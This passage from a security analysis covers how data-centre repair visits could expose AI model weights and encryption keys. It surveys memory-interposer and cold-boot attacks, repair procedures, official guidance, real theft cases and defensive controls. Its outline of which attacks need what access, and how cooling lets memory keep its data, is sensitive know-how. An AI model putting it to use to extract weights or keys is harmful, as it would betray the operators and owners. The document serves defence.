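| Volt Boot, shown only on small boards | Nothing | Ability to start the attacker's program | Resetting on-chip memory at start-up |
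| BadRAM | An altered memory module | Control of the server's software | Alias check at start-up |
| Battering RAM | An interposer, for as long as the attacker wants access | Control of the server's software | Intel's integrity mode, inspection |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | An interposer and recording equipment, until the key leaks | Modified operating system | Inspection |
| DMA | A device in a slot or bay while it copies | None if the IOMMU is off | IOMMU |

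Once WireTap or TEE.fail has produced an attestation key, the attacker can remove the equipment and use the key elsewhere until the manufacturer or the customer stops accepting it. TEE.fail used an old logic analyser to make its recordings, a laboratory instrument that sits outside the server and is much harder to hide than the interposer.

Shutting the server down for a repair protects against a module transplant, because memory modules normally lose their contents after several minutes without power. But the shutdown also gives a technician time to fit an interposer, and the server loads its keys and weights again when it restarts. An operator who relies on memory encryption and a long shutdown therefore also needs to inspect the memory sockets before returning the server to service.

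## Servicing practice, official assessments and known cases

Manufacturers specify in their service manuals which parts a technician can replace while a server is running. Replacing these parts leaves the secrets in memory intact, but on many AI servers it doesn't expose the memory modules. Repairs that do expose the modules normally begin with a shutdown.

### Which repairs need the power off

NVIDIA (2025) allows customers to replace fans and power supplies on a running DGX H100 or H200. The technician has 30 seconds to swap a fan module before parts risk overheating. A power supply swap has the same time limit, and at least four other power supplies must be working. Replacing a drive, a network card, the motherboard battery or a memory module requires a shutdown.

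Other manufacturers differ mainly on drives. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for an eight-GPU server describe its 2.5-inch drives as hot-swap, so a technician can change them while the server is running.

| Repair | Power | Contents of main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fan or power supply, DGX H100 | On | Stay intact |
| Data drive, Lenovo eight-GPU server | On | Stay intact |
| Data drive, DGX H100 | Off | Fade after the shutdown |
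| Boot drive or network card, DGX H100 | Off, motherboard tray partly pulled out | Fade after the shutdown |
| Memory module or TPM, DGX H100 | Off, cables unplugged, tray removed | Fade, probably before the technician reaches the modules |
| H100 GPU, Lenovo server | Off, all power supplies removed | Fade, as do those of the HBM |

NVIDIA's list of parts that customers can replace includes neither processors nor GPUs. Work on the GPU assembly is hard to do unnoticed. Lenovo's *Remove the H100/H200 NVSwitch cold plate module* requires a trained technician, a second person and a lifting device that can support 181 kg to remove the cooling plate from the chips that connect the GPUs. For a GB300 rack, Lenovo assigns the replacement of a whole compute tray to trained technicians. The tray draws its power from a metal bar in the rack, so pulling the tray out cuts the power to its memory.

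Some servers protect their memory modules less well. Dell's *How to replace the System Memory on a PowerEdge XE9680* (2026) shows the modules under a cover and a cooling shroud, and the cover's lock turns with an ordinary screwdriver. Someone who slid a server like this out on its rails with the power cables attached could reach the modules while it was running.

#### Logins, tools and returned parts

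NVIDIA's procedures combine physical work with commands that need administrator rights. Someone has to log in before the repair to find the failed module, and again afterwards to confirm that the server is healthy. A technician who has that login does not need a cold-boot attack to recover data. Operators can avoid giving technicians the login by having their own staff run the commands remotely.

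NVIDIA's recommended tools for the H100 include a laptop, a USB drive with tools and drivers, and another with the operating system installer. A data centre that bans personal devices therefore has to supply this equipment itself. Replacing both boot drives requires reinstalling the operating system, so starting the server from other media can be a normal part of a repair.

After a repair, the customer sends the failed part back to NVIDIA. A memory module will have lost its charge by then, so burn-in is the only concern, but a drive keeps its data. NVIDIA says that setting an access key on the data drives is optional. Without one, a self-encrypting drive unlocks for whoever connects it.

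### Official advice on volatile memory

The US standards institute NIST pays little attention to memory. The July 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), published in final form that September (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), counts RAM as a storage medium but defines volatile storage as losing its contents without power. It advises most organisations to concentrate on non-volatile media. It does not cover techniques for specific technologies, so operators have to look elsewhere to find out how long to wait after cutting power.

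Other sources give widely different times. Dell states that volatile components in one of its server families lose their data immediately. A US rule for video-conferencing equipment, reproduced by ATO Pathways, requires at least 60 seconds without power. The Australian government's rule, *ISM-0351*, requires at least 10 minutes for systems from unclassified to top-secret. The next table compares these times with 3mdeb's results for the 4 GB Kingston module, which was the slowest to lose data of the twelve modules it tested.

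| Source | Time without power | Bit error rate on the Kingston module |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | None | 0.08% after an immediate restart |
| US video equipment rule | 60 s | 46% |
| Australian rule | 10 min | 50%, reached after about 2 min |

The Australian ten-minute rule fits the evidence best. One machine in the 2008 tests still held some data after six minutes without power at its operating temperature, so one or two minutes may be too short, while ten leaves a margin. But none of these waiting times is reliable if someone has cooled the memory, since a module at about −50 °C can keep nearly all its data for ten minutes.

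According to the explanation accompanying the US rule, SRAM keeps data longer than DRAM after the power is turned off. But Mahmod and Hicks found that processor caches, which are SRAM, lost all their data within a few milliseconds.

NIST's advice on drives matters more to an operator worried about technicians. NIST warns that storage media leave an organisation's control when they go to vendors for repair. A failed drive may not accept an erase command, so destroying it can be the only option, which conflicts with returning it to the manufacturer.

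NIST also recommends cryptographic erasure, which makes a drive unreadable by deleting its encryption key. This works only if every copy of the key is gone. If a technician has already copied the key from memory, the drive remains readable to the technician even after the operator deletes its own copies.

### Assessments of AI data centres

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the best-known assessment of the threat to weights. According to Fierce Network, it lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, which include unauthorised physical access, supply chains, and human weaknesses such as susceptibility to bribes. An attack by a dishonest technician could fall under all three, although the technician would be misusing authorised access to the server.

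SecurityWeek reports that RAND wants confidential computing to be standard for model weights, though TEE.fail has since shown how someone with an interposer and control of the server's software can bypass it.

RAND has since published two related reports. One extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the technical knowledge behind a model, and lists 44 methods of attack. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a facility for running models, with its systems divided into separate parts connected by links that carry data in only one direction. The facility would also restrict physical access, which RAND regards as a practical limitation. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

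Other assessments concentrate on different routes of attack. The threat list in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes weight theft as moving very large files out through the main network, the management network or a hidden channel. The report also warns of tampering with hardware before installation, a risk that applies to the replacement parts a technician brings. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists physical access as one of six security layers for AI data centres.

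Companies say more publicly about who can log in to their servers than about who can physically open them. Amazon Web Services says in its public documentation that nobody can log in to the host computers of its Nitro cloud servers or read a customer's memory through them. It also says that many of its server types encrypt memory with keys that never leave the machine. In 2024, OpenAI proposed stricter physical security rules for AI data centres, including constant monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. The proposal doesn't show which of these measures OpenAI has put in place, and outsiders can't easily check either company's statements.

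### Known cases

No prosecution or disclosure of a cold-boot attack in a data centre seems to be public. The documented uses are in research, including the Canadian study that recommended the method to investigators only as a last resort. The public cases from 2025 and 2026 involve people who took hardware, in most cases apparently for its resale value.

The closest case to a dishonest repair technician is from India, where Chennai police in June 2026 arrested a contractor's technician who had maintained computers at the state electricity board for 11 months. According to The New Indian Express' *One arrested for theft of 18 hard disks from TNEB headquarters*, he allegedly put 18 hard disks containing official data in a bag and sold them four days later to a company he had found through Instagram. The board reported 14 disks missing 16 days after the theft, but police recovered 18. Investigators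 were still checking whether money was the only motive.

An American case lasted much longer. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs, RAM* reports that a supervisor with IT support duties allegedly stole parts from at least 46 government computers and traded processors in for store credit over 14 months. Investigators found that processors had been changed in 39 machines, memory modules in six and drives in eight. The supervisor had installed cheaper parts, so the computers still worked. A written order not to move any parts did not prevent the thefts, but hidden cameras recorded some of them during the midnight shift.

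Other thieves had no role in maintaining the machines. In China, two people allegedly took 16 memory modules from hotel gaming PCs and sold them for $115 each, according to *Multiple Esports Hotels In China Become Victim To RAM Theft*. An operator noticed the loss only when some of the PCs developed problems. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves have intercepted more than $100 million of equipment since June 2026, including servers, memory modules and drives. New equipment in transit to a data centre normally holds no customer data.

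These cases show that people who maintain computers steal parts, sometimes for months. None shows an attempt to read a secret from memory. But an operator who discovers a missing module can't tell from its absence whether the thief wanted $115 or an encryption key. Unless the module's contents were encrypted or it had clearly been without power long enough for them to fade, the safe response is to replace every key the server held.

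#### Why the lack of reports says little

The theft of a key is harder to notice than the theft of a disk, because copying the key leaves the original in place. According to Segerdahl, a well-executed cold-boot attack leaves few traces, and an outage during a repair looks normal. If the thief later used the key, the victim might well suspect a software break-in. Companies also have reasons to keep such an incident quiet, although NIST notes that in some places losing control of sensitive data already counts as a breach.

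If we assume that each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of having no public case after 20 attacks would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. When detection is rare, a lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

There may simply have been no attacks to report, because a thief who can bribe an administrator or steal a password has little reason to try recovering data from memory modules.

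### Three visits

What a technician could obtain depends on the hardware and the order of events. For these three visits, we assume that the server has ECC memory and that the technician has no account or accomplice.

| Visit | Without memory encryption | With memory encryption |
|---|---|---|
| A fan replaced on a live DGX H100 | Drives and front ports; memory only through a malicious device in a drive bay | The same |
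| A memory module replaced after the operator has moved the workload and revoked its keys | Faded remnants of old data, and access to the memory sockets | Unreadable remnants, and access to the memory sockets |
| A server pulled from the rack while working | Possibly disk keys and fragments of weights, if the modules are within reach before the power goes off | Encrypted data only, apart from the drives |

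A technician replacing a fan on a running DGX H100 works behind the front panel, which also covers the data drives and the ports for a keyboard, screen and USB devices. The memory modules are in the motherboard tray, which the technician has no reason to touch. The main risk to memory is direct memory access by a malicious device in a drive bay, and the defence against that is a correctly configured IOMMU rather than memory encryption.

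The same job is riskier on a server whose fans are under the top cover, because the technician works beside memory modules that still have power. Removing a module would crash the server at once, or at least cause many errors. An operator would notice the crash but might not identify its cause.

**A memory module after the workload has gone.** This is the safest of the three visits, even without memory encryption, because the technician reaches the modules after several minutes without power, and a revoked credential is useless even if some of its bits have survived. However, an old disk key still decrypts any copy of the disk made before the operator changed the key, and nobody can revoke model weights. The operator therefore has to clear the memory as well as move the workload.

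The remaining risk is to future data. While the tray is on a table with its sockets exposed, the technician could add an interposer before the server goes back into service. This is mainly a danger on a server without memory encryption.

If a DGX is pulled out while running, its memory modules have probably lost their data by the time anyone can touch them. The worst case is a server that slides out on rails with its cables attached, because the modules can be within reach while they still have power. Memory encryption makes the biggest difference here.

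Removing the entire machine makes the attack harder. An AI server is heavy and uses too much power for a small portable battery to keep it running for long. Without power, its HBM would lose its contents along with the rest of its memory. The thief would still have the drives, which are readable if they have neither software encryption nor an access key.

### What each control blocks

Moving the workload and clearing the memory before a service visit removes the data a technician could recover from it. This is the best supported of the five controls because it works regardless of how quickly a module loses its charge or whether someone has cooled it. A restart may be enough to clear main memory on a server with ECC, but operators should confirm this on their own machines. They also have to make sure that the HBM is empty and that the server does not unlock its disks or reload the model before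 the technician arrives.

Waiting with the power off and the case closed prevents anyone from reading leftover charge. The room-temperature measurements support a wait of ten minutes, although 3mdeb tested no server modules. The management controller can record when the main power went off, which is better evidence than the technician's word. The wait has to come before anyone opens the case, because a module that is already cold can retain data for longer than the wait.

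Escorts can stop a technician from opening the server too early, taking an extra module or fitting an unexpected part. The evidence comes only from cases and is mixed. Cameras caught the customs supervisor, who worked at night without anyone watching. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) describes an auditor who was meant to check a buyer's servers. Prosecutors allege that he was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, while one of the accused sent photographs. An escort helps only if they stay, watch and know which parts the job involves. Adding a written list of those parts takes little effort.

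Case-opening sensors detect when someone lifts a cover but do not prevent it. No published study seems to have measured how often they catch intruders or how easily intruders can defeat them. Their value depends on what the alarm triggers. At an assumed 200 GB per second, overwriting 2 TB of memory takes about ten seconds, while erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time. A server that reacts to an opened cover should therefore erase its keys first. On a DGX, the sensor adds less protection because the power is already off when the technician opens the tray.

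Inspecting the server after a repair keeps an interposer or other added device from going into service. Someone has to look at the sockets, because an interposer like the one in Battering RAM can pass the start-up checks. Serial numbers are also weak evidence. In the case Scannell reports, the accused allegedly showed auditors non-working dummy servers, and cameras recorded people using hair dryers to move labels. Photographs of the open motherboard, taken before and after the repair by someone other than the technician, would be harder to fake.

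An automatic inventory can still detect simpler thefts. Thieves had replaced the current Core i7 processors in some of the customs computers with older Pentiums, a swap that any program listing installed parts would have detected the next morning.
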